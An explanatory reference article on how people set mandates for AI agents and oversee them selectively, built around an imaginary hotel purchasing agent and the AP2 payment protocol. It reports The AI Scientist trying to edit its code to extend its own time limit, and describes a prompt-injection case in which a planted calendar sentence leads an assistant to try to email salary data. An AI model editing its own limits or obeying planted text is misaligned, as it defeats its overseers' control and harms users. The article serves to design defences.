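# Human mandates and selective oversight of AI agents in commercial use

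## What an agent's mandate is and why its every action cannot be reviewed

An AI agent is software that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps, and the agent takes them using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, experts have not settled on a stricter definition, but most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. Businesses already use them to answer IT requests, run payroll and write code.

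An imaginary forty-room hotel uses a purchasing agent to order supplies, write to suppliers and pay invoices. The principal is the person or firm an agent acts for, in this case the hotel, represented by its owner. The builder is the company that makes the agent or its underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business or offers it to customers. The hotel is therefore both deployer and principal. When a travel site offers its customers a booking agent, the site is the deployer and each customer is a principal.

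These terms do not cover everyone involved with an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the operator, who may approve or halt actions on the principal's behalf, and from the people whom the agent affects. At the hotel, a duty manager might approve a payment that the owner never sees. The laundry firm waiting for that payment is affected by the agent but gave it no instructions.

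### The parts of a mandate

A mandate is the goal, powers and limits that a principal gives an agent, and the conditions under which they end. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a job, unlike just splitting it into smaller jobs, also hands over authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome.

A one-line instruction leaves most of the mandate open. Zhu and Cai give the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, acceptable airports or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. "Keep the hotel stocked" is similarly incomplete. The owner can specify the mandate part by part, and ask whether any software would enforce each part.

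| Part of the mandate | What the owner tells the agent | What the hotel's systems can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep us in linen, toiletries, cleaning products and breakfast food at sensible prices | Nothing; no setting can hold "sensible prices" |
| Permitted actions | Check stock, order from our twelve suppliers, write to them, pay their invoices | Logins for the stock system, twelve supplier accounts, one mailbox and one payment account |
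| Limit on money | No payment over €500 and no more than €4,000 a week | The bank refuses a payment above either figure |
| Limit on data | Leave guest and staff records alone | The agent's login does not open those records |
| Limit on time | Order only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. | The agent's logins work only in those hours |
| Duty to ask | Check with the manager before using a new supplier or accepting a price rise above 10% | The bank can hold payments to a new payee, but it cannot spot a price rise |
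| Expiry | This ends on 30 September | The logins lapse on that date |

A spending limit written into an agent's instructions depends on the model to respect it, while a limit enforced by an outside service does not. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that buys a flight. The traveller can put a card number and a budget in the agent's instructions, but must then trust the model to respect the budget even if somebody has planted misleading text on a web page that the agent reads. Or the traveller can authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. Similarly, if the hotel's €500 limit exists only in the instructions, the agent can exceed it by misreading an invoice, but a limit enforced by the bank holds even then.

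IMDA advises companies to block a tool where they can, instead of telling the agent to avoid it. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide for itself how to proceed. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, contrasts two cases. An agent that can only call a calculator has very little power, even if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for guidance.

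Permissions control an agent's actions only coarsely, though. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control, observes that it is easier to restrict the resources an agent can reach than everything it might do with them. One setting keeps the purchasing agent out of the guest records, but no comparable setting stops it from promising the baker a two-year contract by email, because an agent allowed to send email can write anything in it.

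A time limit on an agent's authority is fairly easy to enforce, though it is easy to forget. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its authority lapses automatically. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, renews the agent's authority every month. Before each payroll run, the company's human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Signed payment mandates apply similar limits to purchases.

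Such renewals are needed because a login keeps working when circumstances change. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent with standing authority may keep acting under old policies and expired assumptions. If the hotel's owner wrote a mandate for August, when all forty rooms were full, the agent would still buy breakfast for forty full rooms in November. The problem grows when one agent passes work to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical proposals, concludes that delegation needs a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes.

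### The gap between goal, plan and execution

An agent can do the wrong thing without exceeding its permissions. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Passi and Singh studied this gap in a biology laboratory. The model first interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, which the tools then carry out. The agent may misread what the user meant or fill in a missing detail wrongly while planning, or it may make a sound plan and then misuse a tool.

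Suppose the hotel runs short of orange juice. The agent might plan to reorder whatever the kitchen used last week, which is too much if last week included a wedding. Or the plan might be fine, but the agent enters a number of bottles on an order form that counts cases. Either way, the bank will pay the bill as long as it stays under €500.

Sometimes an agent tries to change the limit itself. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system called The AI Scientist, which ran experiments under a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was in a file the system could change, which is a reason to set the hotel's spending cap at the bank rather than in the agent's own settings.

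If the owner closed the gap by specifying everything, she would have little left to delegate. She could name the brand, quantity and delivery date of every item, but a standing order would do that job just as well. She wants an agent because it can notice that another approved supplier has cheaper juice this week, or that a public holiday will delay the bread. In Passi and Singh's terms, she is delegating discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to make the purchase and then makes it.

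Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another. A hired buyer, for example, may have interests of his own and hide what he knows. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models behaved strategically under test. They add that a badly specified objective can lead an agent to do something its principal did not want. They also worry that agents may be too obedient. A human buyer asked to order 4,000 bath towels for a forty-room hotel would telephone the owner, but an agent may start comparing prices because the request breaks no rule.

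### Two meanings of "human-centred"

People use "human-centred" for two separate demands on this kind of arrangement. The first is that authority comes from a person, who sets the goal and the limits that the software enforces. South and colleagues mean this when they call for ways to enforce "human-centered" choices about security and permissions. The second is that oversight fits what a real person can know and do. Passi and Singh break this down into four parts: the overseer knows what the system can and cannot do, sees its actions, can control its behaviour, and has the chance to intervene in time. They point out that a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

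The hotel could meet one demand and fail the other. If the owner writes every limit herself and the manager receives the agent's activity as pages of raw logs, the agent's authority comes from a person, but nobody can really oversee what it does. A clear dashboard would not help much either if the builder had chosen all the limits and the owner had never looked at them.

### When a person can step in

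Oversight can happen before, during or after an action. Beforehand, the user sets budgets and access, supplies context, and perhaps revises the agent's plan, which Passi and Singh call "steering". During the work, a person can watch the agent or respond at an approval gate, where the agent must stop until someone says yes or no. Afterwards, an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. At the hotel, the owner sets the limits in spring, the manager answers payment requests during the day, and a bookkeeper compares invoices with delivery notes on Friday.

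These three people see different things. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong quantity that the agent enters later, and someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. What a person can still change also depends on timing. If the agent asks the manager after it has already paid, the manager can no longer stop the payment. The bookkeeper may get a duplicate payment back from a friendly supplier on Friday, but probably not from a fraudster.

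The amount of human involvement is a separate choice from its timing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user, and treats the choice among them as a design decision that need not follow from how capable the agent is. Suppose the hotel needs new towels before the summer:

- As an operator, the manager plans the purchase and visits the suppliers' sites herself. The agent summarises a product page or fills in a form when she asks.
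- As a collaborator, she shares the work. The agent compares prices while she negotiates with the linen supplier, and she can take over its part at any time.
- As a consultant, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent does the planning and buying. It might ask her how thick the towels should be.
- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs her consent. It has already picked the towels and wants a yes or no on the payment.
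- As an observer, she can read the activity log and shut the agent down, but has no other way to change what it buys.

The consultant and the approver may both receive a message about towels, but the consultant helps make the choice, while the approver only confirms it. The essay leaves open how an approver can avoid rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A hotel manager can also take different roles for different purchases. She could observe purchases of toilet paper, approve the larger food orders and buy a new boiler herself.

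### The arithmetic of full review

The hotel needs to sort its purchasing agent's actions because checking all of them would take too much work. Suppose the agent takes 1,500 actions a day, counting every stock lookup, price check, message and payment, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. The reviews would take 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. The hotel bought the agent to save work, but it would need someone to spend a full working day, without a break, reviewing what the agent did.

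The figures are only illustrative, but halving the review time would still leave more than four hours of review a day, and a minute per action would take 25 hours. Checking anything more than an amount would also probably take longer than twenty seconds. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it to check that one answer would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. IMDA also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

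The alternative is selective oversight, in which people review chosen actions, moments or samples. If the manager spends two minutes on each of 30 actions out of the 1,500, she spends an hour a day on review, and its success depends on whether the right 30 reach her. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, set the level of review for its own IT requests by asking how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer samples that work every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix in another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

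People disagree about what the main check on an agent's actions should be, and there are four main views. The first is that a person should approve each consequential action just before the agent takes it. The second is that people should set limits in advance, have software enforce them, and let the agent act freely within them. The third is that an automated reviewer (a separate model or program that allows or blocks proposed actions) should check the agent's work and refer exceptions to people. The fourth is that the deploying organisation should be responsible for oversight, because an individual user rarely has the time, authority or records to oversee an agent alone.

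## The view that a person should approve each consequential action

On this view, the hotel's purchasing agent can compare towels, fill in the order and draft the payment by itself, but the manager must approve the payment before it goes through. Supporters of approval gates don't expect her to check every stock lookup, so they have to say which actions are consequential and what she needs to know about each one.

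### The case for asking first

If the agent attaches the guest list to an email for the laundry firm, the disclosure can't be undone. A good log would help the bookkeeper explain the mistake later, but it would not prevent it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make this point about all monitoring after the fact in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how to control what agents do with their tools. They also see a weakness in permission given beforehand, because someone who grants an agent access to an account doesn't yet know what sequence of actions the agent will take with it. A €500 limit at the bank lets through a €480 payment to the wrong firm, whereas a manager who has to approve the payment can see the firm's name before the money is sent.

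She may also know something that the agent cannot find out. Perhaps a wedding party cancelled by telephone this morning, or the hotel is in dispute with the laundry firm and its lawyer has advised against paying. Neither fact is in the stock system or the agent's mailbox, so an automated reviewer that reads the same records would miss them too. The owner couldn't have written them into the mandate in spring because they hadn't happened yet. This is probably the best argument for having a person approve the action at the time, because even better software would miss such facts unless someone entered them.

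Finally, someone must be responsible for each decision. IMDA warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when several parties contribute to an agent's work. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry MDDI's launch statement for IMDA's guidance, presents approval checkpoints as the way to make people "meaningfully accountable" for agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. With an approval gate, the hotel's records would at least show that the manager approved the laundry payment at 10.14 on Tuesday.

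That record doesn't prove that the manager understood what she approved. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone's digital key signed an approval, which is routine, and proving that the person understood and intended what followed, which nobody knows how to do. If the manager clicks yes on a message that reads "Pay invoice 1182?", the hotel has a record of her approving a payment she barely considered.

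The advice that agents should ask before acting predates most of today's agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit and co-authors, covered both approval requirements and restrictions on what an agent can do. OpenAI offered its recommendations as an initial set for others to build on.

By 2026 the advice had become more selective. Researchers, AI developers and officials at an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore that May set out ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight. They wanted people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They listed approval gates alongside live monitoring, batch review of actions, and oversight assisted by other AI systems.

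The Singapore principles also divide responsibility for oversight. Builders should provide the means for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers should decide when it must. If an agent hands part of its job to other agents, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent along the whole chain. The principles therefore support requiring a person's approval for some actions, but not the stronger claim that such approval should be the main check on everything an agent does.

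### Which actions to ask about

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways for people to oversee an agent's actions. The agent can pause for approval before every potentially consequential action, act and then show a person the result before continuing, or run freely until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. Warning signs include sensitive data, an irreversible operation and low confidence. A company that deploys agents can choose a different method for each task and tool.

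IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its framework also covers unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user sets. For the hotel, four criteria matter most:

- **Stakes.** How much could the hotel lose? A wrong order of soap costs a few euros, while a payment to a fraudster could cost thousands.
- **Reversibility.** How much of that loss could the hotel recover? It can return unopened towels for the price of the postage, but it cannot return fish.
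- **Data sensitivity.** Would the action expose information about guests or staff? An email with a passport scan attached may cost the hotel nothing to send and still do serious harm to the guest.
- **Novelty.** Has the agent done this before, with this supplier, in roughly this amount? A tenth order from the same bakery tells the manager less than a first order from a firm she has never heard of.

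Sorting actions by type alone is too crude. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent should read low-risk information under narrow permissions, that a separate system should check medium-risk operations, and that a person should approve external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. The purchasing agent's job is to write to suppliers and pay them, so if the hotel followed this list literally, the manager would have to approve nearly every consequential action it took, including a €6 payment for milk.

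More detailed rules help. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes asking a person to approve payments above a threshold and emails to outside recipients who are not on a trusted list. It separates "hard" rules, which always block an action or send it to a person, from "soft" rules, which only raise a warning that the software weighs with other information. The hotel might apply a hard rule to new payees and a soft rule to unusually large coffee orders.

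A threshold still applies to each action separately. If the manager sees only payments above €100, the agent could buy €450 of glassware in five orders of €90 without her seeing any of them. The agent might do this without meaning to hide anything, for example because the supplier's site sells glasses in €90 boxes. The rule therefore has to count related purchases together, or a weekly limit has to cover payments below the threshold.

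The reason for an action matters as well. Surapani and colleagues recommend a risk score based on what the agent is trying to do, what data or money it would touch, whether its authority is still valid, whether the behaviour is unusual, and whether untrusted text influenced the request. Suppose the agent tries to order €90 of cleaning fluid. The order is ordinary if the stock count prompted it, but suspicious if a sentence on a supplier's web page did. They add that a score should never override a flat prohibition. If the owner has forbidden the agent to send out guest data, a low score shouldn't make it acceptable.

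Someone also has to make sure that the agent stops for approval. An instruction to "ask the manager first" is no more reliable than a spending limit written in the same place. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, instead put the approval check in software between the agent and its tools. This software can allow an action, block it, remove the objectionable part, or pause it and pass the decision to a person. The deployer specifies where review is mandatory, where the agent may request it, and where it is unnecessary. This only works if every relevant action goes through the software. If a purchasing agent can also order through a form on a supplier's website, an approval check on the payment account won't stop it from placing an order on credit.

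Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 150 times, but a script approved every request that would have gone to a person. The runs therefore show that software can pause an agent and wait for an answer, but not whether a person would give the right one.

### What an approval request must show

Surapani and colleagues consider a request that reads "Allow this action?" close to useless, because the person can't see what authority she is lending to the agent. They list what she needs instead. The table applies their list to an invented case in which the owner has temporarily raised the bank's limit to cover a kitchen refit, and the agent is about to pay the builder's merchant €20,000.

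| What the request should show | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| The operation | Pay an invoice |
| Where it goes | Hartmann Kitchens, to a bank account that the hotel has never paid before |
| The details | €20,000, invoice 2207, due on Friday |
| The kinds of data involved | The supplier's bank details; no guest or staff records |
| What influenced the request | An email on Tuesday announcing new bank details |
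| The authority the agent is using | Permission to pay for the refit, up to €25,000, until 30 June |
| The possible answers | Pay this once, limit what the agent may do, correct the details, or refuse |

The useful lines are the second and the fifth. An email announcing new bank details is a common way to steal a large payment, and a manager who sees it can call the supplier on the number she already has. If the request showed only the firm's name and the amount, both would look right.

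Being able to correct an action also matters. If the manager could only approve or refuse, she would have to refuse the whole payment and start again, even if she only wanted to send it to the old account. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes the details before it goes ahead.

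Surapani and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains a prompt injection, a planted sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant treats the sentence as an instruction and tries to look up the salary, then to email it. Software outside the assistant blocks both actions because the user gave permission only to read the calendar, so it doesn't need to recognise the sentence as malicious. The user then sees what happened and can confirm the block or make an exception.

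In this example the person comes in after an automatic refusal, a more modest role than supporters of approval gates usually have in mind. If she doesn't answer, the action stays blocked. This arrangement also spares her from deciding about actions that a fixed rule can settle. But it would not have helped with the kitchen invoice, because the agent had permission to pay that supplier, so that case depends on the manager's own judgment.

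An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the manager approves a €450 order for towels on Monday, but the supplier is out of stock until Thursday. By then the price may have risen, or another employee may have bought towels elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting how long an approval lasts and how many times the agent can use it. If people have to renew approvals too often, though, they grow tired of it and choose a broad "remember my approval" setting, which stops the requests altogether.

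### A rule for when to ask

This reference combines the four criteria in a simplified calculation of its own, which is not a published standard. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops), and *c* the cost of asking.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p × L*. If it does ask, the reviewer stops some of the harmful actions and the expected loss falls to *(1 − r) × p × L*, but the hotel also pays *c*, whether or not anything was wrong. Asking saves *r × p × L* on average. The agent should therefore ask when:

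**r × p × L > c**

Each criterion affects one of these terms. Higher stakes raise *L*, and the chance of a refund lowers it. Sensitive data also raises *L*, although the loss from a leaked passport scan is hard to price. Novelty raises *p*, or at least makes it harder to estimate. A clear request with the relevant facts raises *r*, and so does a manager who knows something that the agent doesn't.

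Assume that the manager catches half of all harmful actions, so *r* = 0.5. Only experiments with real reviewers can supply a true figure.

In the first example, a €40 order for soap has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the hotel loses the whole amount. Asking the manager takes one minute, which costs €0.50 at €30 an hour. The expected saving from asking is 0.5 × 0.01 × €40, or €0.20, which is less than the cost, so the agent should not ask. With the same probability and cost, asking would break even on a €100 order.

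Suppose the €20,000 kitchen invoice with the changed bank account has only a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, and asking costs €5 because the manager needs ten minutes to telephone the supplier. The expected saving from asking is 0.5 × 0.005 × €20,000, or €50. The agent should ask, even though this payment is less likely to be harmful than the soap order.

The second answer doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Asking the manager would still be worthwhile if she caught only one fraud in ten, since the saving would be €10, and the break-even catch rate is 5%. So a supporter of approval gates can accept that people are poor reviewers and still defend approval for very large payments. For everyday purchases, the result depends heavily on numbers that the hotel can only guess.

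The rule leaves out actions that the manager refuses by mistake. Suppose she wrongly refuses 2% of good soap orders, and each refusal costs €10 because someone has to buy soap at the corner shop. This adds about €0.20 per request on average, which cancels the saving even without counting her time. For the kitchen invoice, a wrong refusal might cost €100 in late fees and delay. At the same 2% rate, that adds only about €2 to the cost of asking.

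It also treats each request as if it had no effect on the others, but more requests may lower *r*. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, have told the US government's standards institute that a serious weakness is approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start agreeing without reading them. If a stream of soap orders lowered the manager's catch rate from 50% to 10%, the expected saving on the kitchen invoice would fall from €50 to €10. That €40 loss is part of the cost of asking about soap, but a calculation made one order at a time leaves it out.

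### Relaxing approvals as the agent proves reliable

A hotel that has just installed its agent doesn't know *p*. One solution is graduated autonomy, in which the agent asks for approval often at first and less often as it builds a good record. Participants at the Singapore exchange endorsed this idea and thought an agent should earn more autonomy instead of receiving it by default.

Cheng and colleagues describe four stages. In the first, the agent only makes recommendations, and a person decides. In the second, people and agents plan and carry out the work together. In the third, the agent performs limited tasks alone under human review, and in the fourth it works more independently within rules that the deployer can audit. The agent advances only after it has proved reliable. The hotel could begin by approving every order, then drop approval for repeat orders below €100, and later raise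 that limit. Cheng and colleagues have not tested their scheme in a working business or compared it with alternatives.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge whether an error-free record is long enough. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without an error, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 error-free actions and about 0.1% after 3,000. The rule works because an agent with a true error rate of 1% would complete 300 actions without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

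If the manager reviews thirty actions a day, she reaches 300 reviews in ten days and 3,000 in a hundred. That is practical for small, frequent purchases but not for the kitchen invoice. With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = €5, the hotel should keep requiring approval for €20,000 payments until the probability of harm falls below 0.05%. By the rule of three, that takes 6,000 error-free payments, or 600 years for a hotel that makes ten such payments a year.

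The agent's small orders can count towards that total only if the agent is as likely to go wrong on them as on consequential actions. A long run of correct soap orders is very weak evidence of how the agent will handle a forged email with new bank details. The actions also need to be independent. If the agent has misunderstood which size of towel the hotel uses, it will get every towel order wrong, and 300 orders that happen to include no towels won't reveal the problem. A fraudster can also wait until the hotel has stopped checking.

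The record applies only to the system that produced it. If the builder replaces the underlying model after ten weeks, the count should start again, even if the new model does better on most tests. The count should also restart if the agent's instructions or tools change. Few deployers would welcome this, since it would bring back approvals that everyone had been glad to lose.

The agent's record may look "error-free" only because the manager missed some errors. If she catches half of them, the upper limit on the true error rate after 300 approvals without a visible mistake is about 2%, and she would need 600 to bring it down to 1%. The bookkeeper may find some of the errors she misses by comparing invoices with deliveries. Without a check like this, a careless reviewer would give the agent an excellent record, and the hotel would relax its approvals because of it.

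Even an accurate record can mislead people about how an agent will perform in the future. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA's warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much when it has been reliable. Graduated autonomy gives the manager a good reason to trust the agent more, but she may then trust it with jobs that the record doesn't cover.

If she stops reviewing soap orders altogether, she also stops collecting evidence about them. She could instead check one order in twenty, chosen at random, and go back to approving every order if she finds a serious mistake. But at that rate, the agent would have to place 6,000 orders before she had checked another 300.

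## The view that people should set limits in advance and let the agent act within them

Supporters of this view want the hotel's owner to set limits before the agent places its first order: what it may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. Software then checks each purchase against those limits for her.

### The case for deciding once

The owner has much better conditions for making a decision than the manager who answers an approval request, even if both are sensible. The owner can set limits on a quiet afternoon, with last year's accounts and the summer bookings in front of her. The manager may have to answer while a guest waits at the desk and the supplier insists by email that the price ends at noon.

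Fixed (or "deterministic") code can then apply her decision to every transaction. This is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, which a language model may not. Under a €1,200 limit, the code blocks a €1,260 payment whether the order is the first of the day or the fiftieth, and an email from a supplier can't change the result.

In the earlier rule for when to ask, *c* is the cost of a check and *r* is the catch rate. When a program checks payments against the limits, *c* is close to zero, so even a €40 soap order is worth checking. But *r* is close to 100% only for payments that break a limit, and is zero for bad payments within the limits.

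A limit enforced outside the agent, like the flight budget held at the booking service, also still holds when planted text misleads the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules that Google published in 2025 for purchases by agents, relies on this. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A misled agent may still choose a bad product, but the possible loss is limited. Similarly, if the bank had paid only into accounts that the owner had already checked, it would have refused to pay the €20,000 kitchen invoice into the supposed new account of Hartmann Kitchens, whether or not the manager noticed the suspicious email.

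Some purchases can't wait for the user's approval. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. If the agent had to ask first, the tickets might sell out before the user replied.

The owner still can't set limits for events she hasn't foreseen, such as the cancelled wedding. Supporters can reply that the agent's authority should expire soon after it is due to finish the job, which leaves less time for such surprises.

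### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

Online payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a site she trusts. When an agent places the order, the merchant can't tell whether anyone gave it permission. Under AP2, the agent therefore presents a mandate with a digital signature, which lets the merchant check who approved the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

Version 0.1 of AP2 called its documents Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed mandate approves one exact purchase. The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

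- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and places the order. At the hotel, this is the purchasing agent.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads a mandate and consents to it. The owner uses her banking app.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment, after checking that the agent may use it. The hotel's bank does this.
- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the agent has permission to buy them.
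- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant and checks that it belongs to this particular order.

Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to use a language model, and the merchant, credential provider and processor may use one too, but the trusted surface, which shows the owner the consent screen, must not. If a language model ran that screen, text planted on a supplier's website might lead it to display €120 while the owner was signing for €1,200. AP2 also requires fixed code for every check of a mandate, even if a merchant uses an agent for the rest of its sales work.

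One company can fill several roles. The builder of the shopping agent may also supply the consent screen, as long as that part of the app contains no language model. AP2 allows two arrangements for signing. In one, the owner signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank, and any merchant that trusts the issuer can accept her signature. In the other, the agent's builder signs after she agrees on its consent screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but every merchant must then decide which builders to trust, and the builder has to keep its signing key where the agent can't reach it.

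The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. In their closed form, both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed description of the basket. Any change to the basket changes the hash, so the agent can't obtain a payment for bed sheets and use it for a television.

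### Buying with the owner present and absent

When the owner is present, she approves the exact purchase. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which signs them after the owner reads them and confirms with her fingerprint. The bank then checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a code the merchant can use to collect this payment. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket before it takes the money.

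This is an approval gate with better records. AP2's specification even notes that an ordinary online checkout could often replace it. The protocol adds more when the owner is absent, because she then approves the limits and leaves the agent to approve the purchase:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and repeats back to the owner what it thinks she wants.
2. She reads the limits on the trusted surface and consents to them. The signed mandates contain an expiry time and the agent's public key, which others can use to recognise its signature. Another agent can't use them without the matching private key.
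3. The owner leaves. The agent goes shopping, and a merchant signs a basket.
4. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket, and signs them with its own key.
5. The bank receives the open and closed Payment Mandates and compares the exact payment with the limits. If it complies, the bank issues a payment token.
6. The merchant receives the token and both Checkout Mandates, and compares the basket with the limits on goods.
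7. The processor checks that the payment and the basket belong together, and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt that records success or an error.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. The checks listed for merchants and credential providers don't include whether the user has changed her mind, so a short expiry limits how long the agent can act on authority she no longer wants it to have.

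If a merchant can't tell whether a basket meets a limit, it can also return an error that brings the owner back to approve the exact purchase. This is a kind of escalation, although the hotel doesn't control when it happens.

Receipts help prevent an agent from using the same spending authority twice. Without some protection, an agent with a €1,200 mandate could take it to two merchants and spend up to €2,400. AP2 forbids the agent to approve a second purchase under the same mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the first, and builders must protect those receipts from the agent's language model. The bank may refuse overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require it to. If the builder implements the rule badly and the bank doesn't check for overlapping purchases, the agent could exceed the owner's limit.

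### Sixty sheets by Friday

On Monday, the owner asks the agent for sixty double sheets by Friday, from Weber Linen or Northgate Textiles, for no more than €1,200 in total. The order exceeds the agent's usual €500 payment limit, so she lets it use a second card for this purchase. AP2 can express some of these requirements better than others.

| What the owner wants | How AP2 can express it | Who checks it |
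|---|---|---|
| Buy only from Weber or Northgate | Lists of allowed merchants and payees | The merchant and the bank |
| Sixty sheets for double beds | A list of acceptable product codes and a quantity of 60 | The merchant |
| No more than €1,200 | A maximum payment of 120,000 cents | The bank |
| Order by Friday | An expiry time or a latest payment date | The bank, and the merchant if there is an expiry time |
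| Delivery by Friday | No constraint type | Nobody |
| Thick cotton that survives the laundry | No constraint type, except by listing only suitable product codes | Nobody |

Version 0.2 defines ten types of constraint. Two apply to the Checkout Mandate and limit the merchants and the items. The other eight apply to the Payment Mandate and limit the payee, the card or account, the company that initiates the payment, the amount of one payment, the total budget, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, the payment date, and the Checkout Mandate the payment belongs to.

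None of these constraint types covers the delivery deadline. The payment date only limits when the agent pays, so the agent could pay on Thursday for sheets that arrive the following Tuesday and still comply with the mandate. AP2's own concert ticket example has a similar problem. No constraint type covers "close to the main stage", so the user would have to list codes for acceptable seats.

Suppose the agent first finds suitable sheets at Weber for €21 each, or €1,260 in total. Weber would accept the Checkout Mandate, because the merchant, product and quantity are correct and the price limit is in the other document. But the agent has to go to the bank first, and the bank refuses because €1,260 is over the €1,200 limit, so Weber never receives a payment token.

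On Wednesday, the agent finds similar sheets at Northgate for €19 each. The total is €1,140, so the bank issues the token, Northgate accepts the order, and the hotel gets its sheets.

The agent could instead have chosen Northgate's polyester sheets at €19.50 each, plus €20 for delivery, for a total of €1,190. The hotel can't use polyester sheets, but their product code is on the list of acceptable items. The agent put it there when it drafted the mandate, and the owner didn't recognise it among fourteen codes. The merchant, product, quantity and price all comply with what she signed, so the purchase would have gone through.

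A lower limit wouldn't solve this. With a limit of €1,150, the bank would have refused the polyester sheets, but only by luck, and it would also refuse good cotton ones on a day when they cost €1,160. The owner needed to notice the wrong product code before she signed. Signing the mandate was a form of approval, and like any approval, it is a weak safeguard if nobody reads the request properly.

The list of items is restrictive in other ways. AP2 requires the exact quantity, so the owner can't ask for "about sixty", and it doesn't let the agent split one open Checkout Mandate across several baskets. If Weber has forty sheets and Northgate has twenty, the agent needs new authority. The owner could leave out the list, but then the agent could spend €1,200 on anything in either shop unless the merchant asked her to confirm.

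Companies can define new constraints, such as a limit on the delivery date. They must specify what data each constraint contains and how to check it, and a merchant or bank that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This default is safe, but it would make a delivery limit useless until enough suppliers supported it.

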